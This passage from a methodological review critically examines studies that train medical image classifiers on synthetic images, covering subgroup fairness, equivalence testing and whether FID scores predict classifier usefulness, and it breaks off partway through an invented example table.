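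Real classifiers don't follow this conversion exactly, so it is better to measure sensitivity directly. *CompDiff* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) did this in a comparison of two generators of chest X-rays. On MIMIC-CXR, switching to the better generator raised AUROC by 0.0075 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and 0.0076 for pneumonia. But sensitivity at 90% specificity rose by 3.1 percentage points for pneumothorax and only 1.3 for pneumonia.

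With the better generator, the classifiers caught 70.7% of pneumothorax cases on MIMIC-CXR instead of 67.6%, and 42.6% on CheXpert instead of 39.8%. A gain of three points would mean finding three more of every 100 patients with a collapsed lung. The detection rate fell by about 28 points at another hospital, and no choice of generator came close to making up the difference.

Ibrahim and colleagues state that, for these figures, they used the test results to choose each threshold so that specificity would be 90%. A hospital has to choose its threshold beforehand, and a threshold that gives 90% specificity in Boston may give a much higher or lower specificity in California. For a realistic comparison, researchers can set each arm's threshold on validation images, keep it fixed, and report both sensitivity and specificity at every external hospital.

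### CompDiff: one generator against another

CompDiff is a diffusion model that handles a patient's age, sex and race separately from the text describing the disease, so it can generate combinations that are rare in its training data. Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with RoentGen-v2, the generator that Moroianu and colleagues developed. They made four fixed collections of synthetic X-rays with each generator and trained four classifiers on each collection. They tested all 32 classifiers on the same real images from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and repeated the comparison with pretraining and with mixed training.

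The table gives the average AUROC with CompDiff images over eight labels, followed by the difference from RoentGen-v2 and its 95% interval.

| Training | MIMIC-CXR (internal) | CheXpert (external) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 0.796; +0.011 (0.007 to 0.016) | 0.736; +0.009 (0.004 to 0.014) |
| Synthetic pretraining, then real | 0.859; +0.001 (−0.003 to 0.005) | 0.784; +0.003 (−0.001 to 0.007) |
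| Real and synthetic mixed | 0.847; +0.001 (−0.001 to 0.003) | 0.753; −0.006 (−0.010 to −0.003) |

Classifiers trained only on synthetic images did better with CompDiff's images in both the internal and external tests. When the training data also included real images, there was no clear difference on MIMIC-CXR, and CompDiff was slightly worse on CheXpert. The intervals cover variation between classifier runs but not between generators or test patients.

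None of this shows that synthetic images improve a classifier, because the comparison doesn't include one trained only on real X-rays. The team did train such a classifier, but used it in a separate experiment on test sets. Any of the six CompDiff scores could therefore be above or below what real X-rays alone would have achieved. The supplement does let us compare ways of using the synthetic images. Pretraining beat mixing by 0.012 on MIMIC-CXR with either generator, and by 0.022 to 0.031 on CheXpert. Moroianu and colleagues also found pretraining better than mixing, but by only 0.002 on CheXpert.

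In the same article, CompDiff also came out ahead in 40 of 48 pretraining set-ups on each test set. The set-ups share training data, synthetic images and test patients, so their results are far from independent. CompDiff led less often when the classifier started from a network pretrained on everyday photographs (17 of 24 set-ups) than when it started from random weights (23 of 24).

### Gains for under-represented groups

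*Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2023) studied whether synthetic images help under-represented patients, using tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin images. According to Moroianu and colleagues, a classifier that Ktena and colleagues trained only on synthetic images had an AUROC 5.2% above that of the baseline trained only on real images. The fairness analysis examined sex and race separately, on one external dataset.

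Moroianu and colleagues also looked at combinations of demographic traits, such as Black women or men aged 40 to 60. Their synthetic collection included 97,903 X-rays of Asian patients, 40 times the number of real ones. Pretraining on the collection significantly raised AUROC for all eight groups defined by sex and race on CheXpert, and for all but Asian women on MIMIC-CXR. AUROC for Asian women may not have improved, or the test set may have included too few of them to show a gain.

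A subgroup needs its own sample-size calculation because it can be small even when the whole test set is large. Ibrahim and colleagues used a similar MIMIC-CXR test set of 7,039 images, of which 298 showed Asian patients. Other things being equal, the standard error of a gain is nearly five times as large in that group as in the whole set. For the rarest of the eight labels, the group had only six positive images. By the formula for DeLong's test, with the same assumed spread as before, the gain for that label would have to be about 0.08 to be significant. CheXpert had 3,241 images of Asian patients and at least 139 positives for every label, which lowers the required gain to about 0.017.

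Scores from small groups can also be badly wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues tested one classifier on 51 real X-rays of Asian women aged 60 to 80 and got an AUROC of 0.878, with an interval of 0.82 to 0.93. On a separate set of 211 X-rays from the same demographic group, its AUROC was 0.783.

#### Whether the gap has narrowed

A small group can gain without catching up to the others. To show that it gained more than another group, researchers have to test the difference between the two gains. Suppose Asian patients gain 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02, and White patients gain 0.02 with a standard error of 0.005. Both gains are significant, but the difference of 0.03, with a standard error of √(0.02² + 0.005²) = 0.021, is not. Even with two groups of equal size, detecting a difference between gains takes four times as many patients as detecting an overall gain of the same size.

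Moroianu and colleagues measured the gap in AUROC between the best and worst groups, with these 95% intervals:

| Test images | Groups by | Gap, real only | Gap, synthetic pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | sex and race | 0.149 (0.110–0.188) | 0.149 (0.105–0.193) |
| CheXpert | sex and race | 0.051 (0.027–0.075) | 0.038 (0.021–0.055) |
| MIMIC-CXR | sex and age | 0.110 (0.084–0.137) | 0.104 (0.084–0.123) |
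| CheXpert | sex and age | 0.114 (0.096–0.133) | 0.085 (0.074–0.097) |
| NIH | sex and age | 0.210 (0.164–0.256) | 0.168 (0.153–0.184) |
| PadChest | sex and age | 0.295 (0.259–0.331) | 0.315 (0.287–0.342) |

The paper describes the second row as a 25.5% reduction, but the change of 0.013 is well within the uncertainty of the two figures. If the two intervals are treated as independent, only the fourth row shows a reduction clearly larger than chance would explain. A paired test on the same patients might be more sensitive. On PadChest, the gap grew even though pretraining raised overall AUROC by 0.060.

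The measure also favours large groups. The gap between the best and worst of eight noisy scores is never zero, even if the classifier performs equally well on every group. If each group's AUROC has a standard error of 0.02, the expected gap from chance alone is 0.057.

The evidence on underdiagnosis, the share of patients with disease in whom the classifier finds nothing wrong, is stronger. The gap between groups narrowed in all six comparisons, by 15.5% to 22.9%. But underdiagnosis depends on the decision threshold. A classifier that reports disease more readily misses fewer patients in every group, which can shrink the gap. In the comparisons by sex and age, the classifiers trained only on synthetic images had the smallest gaps, but on MIMIC-CXR they were worse at ranking patients than the classifier trained only on real images. Reporting false alarms for each group would show whether the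 narrower gaps came with more false alarms among patients without disease.

#### Synthetic test images for rare groups

Ibrahim and colleagues also used synthetic X-rays to test a classifier on groups with few real patients. They measured how far each AUROC estimate fell from the AUROC on a larger set of real images. In the nine rarest groups, the average error was 0.023 with CompDiff images and 0.074 with a small real test set, which had 6 to 47 images per group. In the nine most common groups, the real images gave a smaller error, 0.010 against 0.038.

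Testing on synthetic images could help a hospital spot a group that its classifier serves badly, but it is a risky way to measure the gain from synthetic training. The experiment used one classifier, trained on real X-rays. But a classifier trained on CompDiff images would have an advantage on a CompDiff test set, for the same reason that synthetic test cells could have inflated the scores in the CytoDiff study.

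## Replacing real images, and how to show there is no difference

Most of the studies so far added synthetic images to the real ones. Some researchers instead replace real training images with synthetic ones. A hospital might want this because it can't share its patients' images but could share generated ones, or because it hopes to collect and label fewer images. In both cases, the team wants to show that the replacement makes little or no difference to the classifier's performance, which an ordinary significance test can't do.

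### The bone marrow study

Eckardt, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples*, used microscope images from 1,251 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), 51 with a rare form of AML, acute promyelocytic leukaemia (APL), and 236 stem cell donors, with one image per person. They trained a GAN on these images, then trained classifiers to tell apart two groups at a time. They replaced the classifiers' real training images with synthetic ones in steps of 10%, until no real images remained. At each step they tested the classifiers on real patients, using five-fold cross-validation.

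| Task | Accuracy, all real (95% interval) | Accuracy, all synthetic | AUROC, all real | AUROC, all synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML or donor | 97.0% (95.2–98.3) | 97.2% (95.7–98.4) | 0.996 | 0.967 |
| APL or donor | 97.2% (95.5–98.8) | 91.3% (90.2–93.0) | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| AML or APL | 97.7% (97.1–98.6) | 97.7% (97.0–98.7) | 0.992 | 0.965 |

Performance was less stable than Eckardt and colleagues claim. They call it remarkably stable because AUROC stayed above 0.95 at every step, but for AML against donors, the share of patient pairs that the classifier ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 3.3%, and the 95% intervals for the two AUROCs are far apart. For APL against donors, accuracy fell by almost six points. It was even lower, at 86.2%, with 70% of the images replaced, but was 96.1% with 90% replaced. Such large swings between neighbouring steps suggest that the result at any single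 step is weak evidence. The team reports no test of difference or equivalence.

Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. With 90% of the images replaced, the AML-or-donor classifier has an accuracy of 99.3% but a recall of only 0.879. Both figures can be correct for the same test images only if the positive class makes up less than 6% of them, but even the smaller group, donors, made up 16% of the people in that task.

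In a separate experiment, the team kept all the real images and added synthetic ones. Accuracy in distinguishing APL from donors rose from 94.2% to 97.1%. But the classifier trained only on real images had scored 97.2% in the replacement experiment, so this 2.9-point gain is about the same size as the 3.0-point difference between the two real-only results.

### The blastocyst study

A blastocyst is an embryo about five days after fertilisation. Fertility clinics grade its expansion, its inner cell mass and its outer layer (the trophectoderm) to decide which embryo to transfer. Narahari, Rajendran and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading*, built diffusion models that produce an image with a requested grade. For each of the three features, they trained a classifier on 4,000 real images and tested it on 1,000 others,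 repeating this over five folds.

They then replaced 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the training images with synthetic ones of the same grade and focal depth. The training set stayed the same size, so every arm trained for the same number of steps. They tried three guidance settings, which control how strictly the generator follows the requested grade. The table shows the range of accuracy changes across those settings, in percentage points, calculated from the published fold results.

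| Feature (real-only accuracy) | 20% replaced | 40% replaced | 60% replaced | 80% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion (60.4%) | −2.5 to −0.9 | −2.8 to −2.5 | −4.6 to −3.5 | −7.3 to −6.2 |
| Inner cell mass (66.4%) | −0.7 to +0.1 | −1.2 to −0.1 | −4.8 to −2.5 | −7.2 to −4.8 |
| Trophectoderm (75.1%) | −1.4 to −0.2 | −2.5 to −1.9 | −3.9 to −3.6 | −5.4 to −4.8 |

Narahari and colleagues compared each arm with the real-only arm across the five folds. For expansion, even 20% replacement caused a significant loss at all three settings. For the other two features, some losses at 20% and 40% were not significant. Every loss at 60% and 80% was significant. The steady decline is more convincing than any single p-value, and it is consistent with the generated images being useful but not as good as real ones.

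By contrast, adding 20,000 to 24,000 synthetic images to all 4,000 real ones raised accuracy by up to 11.4 points for expansion, 10.7 for the inner cell mass and 7.3 for the trophectoderm. However, every model trained for 100 epochs, so those with the largest training sets also took six or seven times as many optimiser steps as those trained on the real images alone.

### Saving images or sharing them

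Neither study shows that a clinic could collect fewer images. Narahari and colleagues trained their generators on 85,716 graded images from the same clinic and year as the classifier's. When they replaced 80% of the classifier's images, it still trained on 800 real ones, but its generator had trained on 107 times as many. A clinic would need those 85,716 images to build the same generator, and if it had them, it could train the classifier on them directly. The paper also doesn't describe keeping the classifier's test images out of the generator's training set.

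The bone marrow study has both problems. Eckardt and colleagues trained the GAN on the full leukaemia cohorts and don't mention holding out test patients or retraining it in each fold. So even the "fully synthetic" classifier depended on images from all 1,302 leukaemia patients, probably including those it was later tested on. The team acknowledges the paradox that a GAN meant to compensate for a small dataset needs a large one for training.

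The generator's larger training set matters less if the aim is to share data, since the hospital that trains the generator already has the images. Thalhammer, Ogórek and colleagues (2026) designed their experiment with data sharing in mind in *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling*. They trained classifiers to detect pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) on 38,000 real or 38,000 synthetic CT slices, with ten runs each, and kept the 91 test patients separate from the start. The real slices came from 871 patients. The synthetic ones drew on the same 871 and on 934 more, whose scans had trained the generator. AUROC was 0.872 with real slices and 0.862 with synthetic ones. A hospital that received the synthetic set instead of the real one would lose little performance, but the result doesn't show that it could have produced such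 a set from 38,000 slices of its own.

To test whether synthetic images reduce the number of real images needed, researchers would have to remove the replaced images from the generator's training set as well as the classifier's. They would also have to train a classifier on the remaining real images alone. If a classifier trained on 1,600 real images performs as well as one trained on those images plus 2,400 synthetic ones, the synthetic images contributed nothing. Neither replacement study reports this comparison.

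The placebo group plays the same role in drug trials. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to detect a real difference. A trial that lacks it makes two treatments look more alike than they are. In classifier experiments, unreliable labels and patient overlap between training and test sets can likewise narrow the gap between arms. In the blastocyst study, four embryologists who regraded real embryos matched the recorded expansion grade only 47% of the time. Such flaws make it easier to claim that there is no difference, although they usually make an improvement harder to show.

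### Why a non-significant loss does not show equality

The blastocyst team took a p-value above 0.05 to mean that a given share of real images could be replaced. Under this rule, a less precise experiment can make more images seem replaceable. With two folds instead of five, fewer performance losses would have reached significance, and the "replaceable" share would have appeared larger. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain that such a p-value can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the study was too small or too variable to detect one.

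No test can show that a difference is exactly zero. Researchers can show that it is too small to matter, provided they first define how large a difference would matter. That threshold is the equivalence margin, Δ. They can then make one of two claims:

- Non-inferiority: the synthetic arm is not worse than the real one by more than Δ.
- Equivalence: the synthetic arm is neither worse nor better by more than Δ.

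Non-inferiority is usually enough for a replacement study, because nobody would object if the synthetic images turned out to be better.

### Two one-sided tests

The standard method for equivalence uses two one-sided tests, known as TOST. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains how it reverses the usual logic: the null hypothesis is that a meaningful difference exists, and the data have to rule it out. One test asks whether the data rule out a loss of Δ or more, and the other whether they rule out a gain of Δ or more. For a measured difference d with standard error SE, the test statistics are

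z(loss) = (d + Δ) / SE and z(gain) = (d − Δ) / SE

The data support equivalence if z(loss) is above 1.645 and z(gain) is below −1.645, which makes both one-sided p-values less than 0.05. With few runs, researchers use the t-distribution instead. A simpler check that gives the same result is whether the 90% confidence interval, d ± 1.645 × SE, lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

Suppose a team sets a margin of 2 points, then replaces some of the real images with synthetic ones, and accuracy falls by 0.5 points.

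| | Standard error 1.0 | Standard error 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary two-sided p-value | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| p-value against a loss of 2 points or more | 0.067 | 0.006 |
| p-value against a gain of 2 points or more | 0.006 | below 0.001 |
| 90% interval | −2.1 to +1.1 | −1.5 to +0.5 |
| Equivalence within 2 points | not shown | shown |

The measured loss is the same in both studies, and neither result is significant in an ordinary test for a difference. Only the more precise study rules out a loss of 2 points. The ordinary p-value is higher in the study that fails to show equivalence, so it can't be used to judge equivalence here.

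The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test is one-sided and allows a 5% error rate. Using two tests doesn't raise the overall error rate above 5%, because both have to succeed and the true difference can't be beyond both margins at once. The European Medicines Agency is stricter and asks for a 95% interval. The example with a standard error of 0.6 would still pass, with a 95% interval of −1.7 to +0.7.

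If two classifiers disagree on 9% of test images, as in the earlier invented example, a standard error of 1.0 points requires about 900 images, and 0.6 points requires about 2,500. With 500 images, the 90% interval extends 2.2 points to each side, so even a measured difference of zero would fail the equivalence test. Variation from retraining would widen the interval further.

#### The blastocyst results again

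Eight of the blastocyst replacement results were not significant. The published accuracies for each fold are enough to calculate 90% intervals, which are compared here with a margin of 2 points. The comparison is only an illustration because nobody set that margin beforehand.

| Feature and share replaced | Guidance setting | Difference | p-value | 90% interval | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
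| Inner cell mass, 20% | 2.5 | −0.6 | 0.52 | −2.3 to +1.2 | no |
| | 5.0 | +0.1 | 0.86 | −1.3 to +1.5 | yes |
| | 7.5 | −0.7 | 0.48 | −2.8 to +1.3 | no |
| Inner cell mass, 40% | 2.5 | −0.1 | 0.86 | −1.7 to +1.4 | yes |
| | 7.5 | −1.0 | 0.36 | −3.2 to +1.1 | no |
| Trophectoderm, 20% | 2.5 | −0.6 | 0.34 | −1.7 to +0.5 | yes |
| | 7.5 | −0.2 | 0.55 | −0.7 to +0.4 | yes |
| Trophectoderm, 40% | 5.0 | −1.9 | 0.09 | −3.7 to −0.1 | no |

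Four of the eight results stay within the margin. But the five folds share most of their training images, and Nadeau and Bengio's correction for this overlap makes each interval 1.5 times as wide. Only one result then stays within the margin, 20% replacement for the trophectoderm at a setting of 7.5. The abstract correctly states that synthetic images could replace up to 40% of real ones in some cases "without a statistically significant loss in accuracy", but the evidence for equivalence at 40% is weak.

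To find the largest share of real images that synthetic ones can replace, a team can test shares from smallest to largest and stop at the first failure. It needs no correction for multiple comparisons if it fixes that order in advance, but it does need one if it tries every share and setting and reports whichever passes.

#### Significant and equivalent at once

A difference can also be statistically significant and still lie within the margin. Thalhammer and colleagues found a loss of 0.010 in AUROC, significant at the 0.05 level. Even if the p-value was just below 0.05, the 90% interval would run from about −0.018 to −0.002, which is inside a margin of 0.02. The true interval is probably wider, because the 4,000 test slices came from only 91 patients.

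### Choosing the margin

The result depends on the margin, so researchers have to choose it before they see the data and base it on what matters to patients. *Making 'null effects' informative* (2018) gives an example from back pain, which patients rate on a 100 mm scale. They start to feel "slightly better" at a change of 9 mm, so smaller changes are arguably unimportant. Patients can't feel a change in AUROC, so a team testing a classifier has to translate a loss in AUROC into missed diagnoses and false alarms.

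Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a year with a disease, and its doctors would accept no more than five extra missed cases. The margin for sensitivity is then 0.5 percentage points. A margin of 2 percentage points would allow 20 extra missed cases. Specificity needs its own margin, based on how many unnecessary follow-up tests the hospital could accept, and the synthetic arm has to meet both margins.

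A margin that looks reasonable can be meaningless when applied to overall accuracy. In the bone marrow study, 96.1% of the leukaemia patients had AML rather than APL. If the test patients had the same mix, a program that never diagnosed APL would score 96.1%, only 1.6 points below the classifier trained on real images. In a large enough study, this program would count as non-inferior within a margin of 2 points.

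In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a guide for engineers and computer scientists, Krishnamachari (2026) also recommends basing the margin on a practical requirement instead of a round number, and suggests a known noise floor as one basis. For a medical classifier, a noise floor is a poor substitute for a clinical reason, because a systematic loss of performance can harm patients even when it is smaller than the variation between training runs.

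Stricter margins require many more test images. If the two arms are equally sensitive but disagree on 9% of diseased images, a team needs about 1,400 diseased test images for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority within 2 percentage points, and about 22,000 to show it within 0.5 points. The European Medicines Agency says that when a trial of feasible size can't rule out a relevant loss, researchers should admit this rather than pick a margin they can achieve. It also doesn't accept a treatment's other expected advantages as a reason for a wider margin. By the same reasoning, a team shouldn't use the privacy benefit of synthetic images to justify a margin that allows more missed diagnoses. It should report the loss of sensitivity and the privacy benefit separately, so that others can decide whether the benefit justifies the loss.

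### When added images make no difference

When adding synthetic images produces no significant change, the same equivalence test can show that any effect is smaller than a chosen margin, but only if the confidence interval is narrow enough. In Dietrich and McShannon's emphysema study, the interval was far too wide to show equivalence within any reasonable margin.

The chest X-ray study by Moroianu and colleagues was more precise. Mixing synthetic X-rays with real ones changed AUROC on MIMIC-CXR by −0.002 (p = 0.67), which implies a standard error of about 0.005 and a 90% interval of roughly −0.010 to +0.006. If the team had fixed a margin of 0.02 beforehand, this would have been good evidence that mixing made no meaningful difference to those trained networks on patients from that hospital. Mixing raised AUROC at other hospitals, so equivalence has to be tested separately at each one.

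A team deciding whether to build a generator may need only one of the two tests. If the cost is justified only by an AUROC gain of at least 0.01, the team can check whether the upper end of the interval falls below 0.01. It does in the MIMIC-CXR comparison, so a hospital concerned only with similar patients could reasonably have decided against mixing in synthetic images.

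## Whether image-quality scores can stand in for a classifier test

Every test described so far requires researchers to train classifiers, often many times, and score them on labelled images from real patients. In many papers on medical image generators, researchers skip this step. They report a score for how closely the generated images resemble real ones, or ask doctors how realistic the images look, and treat a good result as a sign that the images would be useful for training.

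### How the scores work

The most common score is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. To calculate it, researchers pass real and generated images through Inception-v3, a network that learned to classify everyday photographs. The network turns each image into 2,048 numbers, called features. The researchers then work out the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features (how much they vary, separately and together) for the real images (r) and the generated ones (g):

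FID = |μ(r) − μ(g)|² + tr(Σ(r) + Σ(g) − 2(Σ(r)Σ(g))^½)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If there were only one feature, this would be the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A generator with a mean of 6 and the right spread has an FID of 1, and so does a generator with the right mean and a standard deviation of 1. The first makes images that are all slightly off, and the second makes images that are too alike.

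Precision and recall separate these two faults. Precision is the share of generated images that fall close to real images in the feature space, and recall is the share of real images that fall close to generated ones. A generator that produces one flawless melanoma over and over has a precision of 1 and a recall near 0. (This recall has nothing to do with a classifier's recall, its sensitivity.)

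None of these scores depends on the labels. If a team swapped the labels "melanoma" and "mole" on its synthetic images, FID would stay the same and the classifier would learn the wrong diagnoses. A generator that copied its training set exactly would also get a perfect FID, precision and recall against that set, even though it added no new images.

FID also needs about 2,048 real and 2,048 synthetic images for usable covariance matrices. The skin-lesion collection ISIC 2018 has that many training images for only one of its seven diagnoses. The other six have between 92 and 890, so researchers can't calculate a reliable FID for the rare diseases they most want to generate.

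### The case for using them

FID is easy to compute because it takes one pass through an existing network, with no diagnostic labels and no classifier to train. It also has some theoretical support. The bound that Shidani and colleagues derived grows with the Wasserstein distance between real and synthetic images, and FID is a squared Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions fitted to the images' Inception features. A lower FID should therefore mean less bias from the generator, provided that those features capture what matters for the diagnosis. They may not capture a faint shadow in a lung, because Inception was trained on photographs of things like dogs and cars.

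Image-quality scores sometimes agree with expert judgment. *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation* (2023) reports a significant correlation between experts' realism ratings and a Fréchet distance computed with another network trained on everyday photographs.

Realism is hard to rate, and it may not determine how useful an image is for training a classifier. In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025), radiologists tried to tell synthetic X-rays from real ones. Bad cropping was a good clue that an image was synthetic. The radiologists also mistook real X-rays for synthetic ones because the images showed pacemakers, catheters or surgical clips. A classifier might still learn well from badly cropped X-rays, and its training images need to include pacemakers.

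Doctors may be more useful as a filter. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* describes a 2026 study by Nagi and colleagues in which paediatric dermatologists approved or rejected each synthetic image. Training with only the approved images produced a better classifier than training with all the synthetic images or none, but the researchers still had to train classifiers to find this out.

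### A skin-lesion study of 16 quality scores

*Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh) directly tests whether quality scores can pick out useful training images. The researchers trained a diffusion model on 8,012 real images from ISIC 2018, saved it at four points in its training, and generated images from each version at four guidance strengths. This produced 275,472 images across 16 configurations. They chose these settings so that image quality would vary, and the earliest version had only about an eighth as much training as the last.

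The team then used 16 scores, one at a time, to select 8,012 synthetic images. Twelve of the scores apply to single images, so the team kept the highest-scoring images for each diagnosis. The other four, including FID, apply to a whole set, so the team used each to choose one configuration and drew images from it at random. Every selection had the same mix of diagnoses as the real data, so class balance can't explain any difference.

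For each selection, the team trained Swin-B, a network pretrained on everyday photographs, on the synthetic images alone. Only its last layer was free to change. The measure was macro-F2, the average over the seven diagnoses of

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

which gives missed lesions more weight than F1 does. These are the results on 2,003 real validation images:

| Training images | Runs | Macro-F2 |
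|---|---|---|
| Real | 1 | 0.542 |
| Synthetic, chosen by FID | 30 | 0.511 |
| Synthetic, chosen by the best single-image score | 1 | 0.500 |
| Synthetic, chosen by the three other whole-set scores | 30 each | about 0.485 |
| Synthetic, chosen at random | 60 | 0.475 |

The other 11 single-image scores did worse than random selection. But each was tested in only one run, and the random selections had a standard deviation of 0.021, so small differences mean little.

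Selecting by FID did better than random selection overall, but the comparison favored FID because the random images came from all 16 configurations, including the poor ones. Selecting by any of the four whole-set scores led to configurations from late in training with weak or no guidance, and all four beat random selection. The team did not try a single configuration chosen at random, so FID may have helped only by avoiding the worst ones. They also didn't train separate classifiers for 13 of the 16 configurations, so the study can't show whether FID ranks the configurations correctly.

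#### Results for each diagnosis

| Diagnosis | Random | FID | Best result | Score that gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actinic keratosis and early carcinoma | 0.343 | 0.375 | 0.596 | feature similarity to the nearest real image (FSIM) |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 0.528 | 0.583 | 0.597 | distance to nearby real images |
| Benign keratosis | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.561 | distance to nearby real images |
| Melanoma | 0.326 | 0.373 | 0.445 | distance to nearby real images |
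| Dermatofibroma | 0.156 | 0.137 | 0.225 | similarity to the average real image of the class |
| Mole | 0.930 | 0.927 | 0.936 | FID and a related score, with features from another network |
| Vascular lesion | 0.548 | 0.680 | 0.680 | FID |

No score was best for every diagnosis. That alone is weak evidence that a score's usefulness depends on the diagnosis, because 16 equally good scores would also produce different winners by chance. The repeated FID runs are more informative. Selection by FID clearly helped with vascular lesions (+0.132) but gave no measurable benefit for dermatofibroma (−0.019, p = 0.08). But the validation set has only 28 vascular lesions and 23 dermatofibromas, and the p-values don't account for variation due to the choice of patients. The score based on distance to nearby real images was best for three diagnoses but did worse than random selection on average, so an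 average can hide large differences between diseases.

#### The benchmark on 1,512 test images

The team combined 15 of the scores into a method for selecting synthetic images. The method weights each score separately for each diagnosis, based on that score's results in the first experiment. It removes images that are too similar to a real training image, then picks at random from the rest, favouring those with a high combined score. An image that scores 0.05 higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be picked.

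This time the team added the synthetic images to the 8,012 real ones and scored the classifiers on the official test set of 1,512 real images, which it had not used in the earlier work. It repeated the experiment with a second network, ResNet-50. Every arm with synthetic images had 30 seeds.

| Synthetic images added | Swin-B, macro-F2 | ResNet-50, macro-F2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 0.515 | 0.558 |
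| 8,012 at random | 0.556 | 0.547 |
| 8,012 chosen by FID | 0.570 | 0.558 |
| 8,012 chosen by the team's method | 0.584 to 0.587 | 0.552 |

With Swin-B, the team's method beat FID by 0.0136 to 0.0164 across four strictness settings for removing near-copies. All four differences were significant after Bonferroni correction (p < 0.02). The four results are not independent, because the versions share their seeds and the filter removed seven images at one of the two loosest settings and none at the other. With ResNet-50, the method scored 0.006 below FID, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.35). Kumarasinghe and colleagues claim a benefit only for Swin-B.

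With Swin-B, selection by FID outperformed random selection by 0.0145 (p ≈ 0.01, calculated from the published standard deviations). With ResNet-50, the difference was 0.011 (p = 0.063).

The 30 seeds changed only which synthetic images the team drew, so the small p-values mean that another draw from the same pool would probably favour the team's method again. They don't show whether the result would hold with a new generator, different starting weights for the classifier, different real training images or new patients, because all of these stayed the same. The test set has only 35 vascular lesions, 43 actinic keratoses or early carcinomas, and 44 dermatofibromas, and each diagnosis counts for a seventh of the score. If the whole gain over FID came from one of these three diagnoses, it would amount to about four or five more lesions classified correctly.

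#### The untested gain over real images

With Swin-B, all 240 classifiers trained with synthetic images scored higher than the classifier trained only on real ones. The average gain was 0.040 with random images and up to 0.071 with Kumarasinghe and colleagues' method. However, all 240 comparisons use the same run of the real-only classifier, and a single run can't show how much that classifier's score would vary, so they describe the comparison without a statistical test.

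The synthetic arms also took at least twice as many optimiser steps per epoch as the real-only arm. With ResNet-50, the single real-only run scored at or above the average of every synthetic arm. To test the gain, the team would need to train each arm repeatedly with different starting weights and the same number of steps.

#### FID and closeness to the training images

The configuration with the best FID also produced the images closest to real training images. On average, they were about as close to the training images as real photographs the generator had never seen, so this doesn't prove memorisation. But the configuration would also have had the best FID if its images had been copies. In the team's own method, removing the 13% of the pool that most resembled training images had no measurable effect on the classifier, so screening for copies separately may do little harm to classifier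 performance.

### A retinal study in which lower FID went with worse classifiers

In *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven scores with results on real test images for 24 versions of three generators. Ten versions were checkpoints from the training of StyleGAN3, a GAN. The other 14 came from two diffusion models, each run with seven different numbers of steps for turning noise into an image.

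StyleGAN3 and one diffusion model, Medfusion, produced photographs of retinas with signs of glaucoma. The team added 75,921 of these to a training set of real photographs, 78,537 without referable glaucoma and 2,616 with it, then trained two classifiers. The other diffusion model produced cross-sectional scans for a test that used only 50 real scans. The task was to outline layers of the retina, so the test is indirect evidence about diagnosis.

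Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree. It compares every pair of generators, counting how often the one with the better score also gave the better result. The counts here follow from the published values of τ.

| Generator | Task | Range of FID | Pairs in which the lower FID gave the better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3 | glaucoma | 17 to 176 | 7 of 45 |
| Medfusion | glaucoma | 68 to 149 | 13 of 21 |
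| Diffusion model for scans | layers of the retina | 126 to 213 | 12 of 21 |

For StyleGAN3, the classifiers got worse as the images came to look more like real ones by FID, and the relationship was significant (p < 0.01). The two diffusion models showed no significant relationship. But with seven versions of each model, significance would have required the version with the lower FID to produce the better classifier in at least 18 of the 21 pairs. These two results are therefore too imprecise to show that FID is useless for diffusion models.

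Using a different score did not help, because the seven scores ranked the generators in much the same order, even though they rely on four different networks, one of them trained on retinal images. Good results on three such scores are therefore little more evidence than a good result on one.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the later StyleGAN3 images may have been less varied, included too few hard cases or matched their labels imperfectly, but they don't claim to know the cause. Class balance may also have contributed. The synthetic images made the two training classes equal in size, while only 3% of the test patients had glaucoma. If a classifier can easily recognise synthetic images, it can learn them as a separate group, and its diagnoses of real patients hardly change. More realistic images would lead it to diagnose glaucoma in far too many real patients. These false positives lower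 F1, the measure used, so better images could have reduced the score even if the classifier ranked patients just as well. AUROC, which measures that ranking, would help to separate these explanations.

The ten checkpoints also come from a single training run. Anything that changed steadily during that run will correlate with FID, so the result may not hold for another GAN, or even for a second run of the same one.

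### Correlations across generators and within them

Wu and colleagues analysed each generator separately. Many comparisons pool several generators instead, which can lead to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a relationship between groups also holds inside each group. Here is an invented example with three generators and three checkpoints of each:

| Generator | FID of its checkpoints | Gain in accuracy, in points |
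|---|---|---|
| Old GAN | 110, 100, 90 | −1.0, −0.7, −1.0 |
| Newer GAN | 70, 60, 50 | 0.0, +0.3, 0.0 |
| Diffusion model | 30, 20, 10 | +1.0, +1.3, +1.0 |

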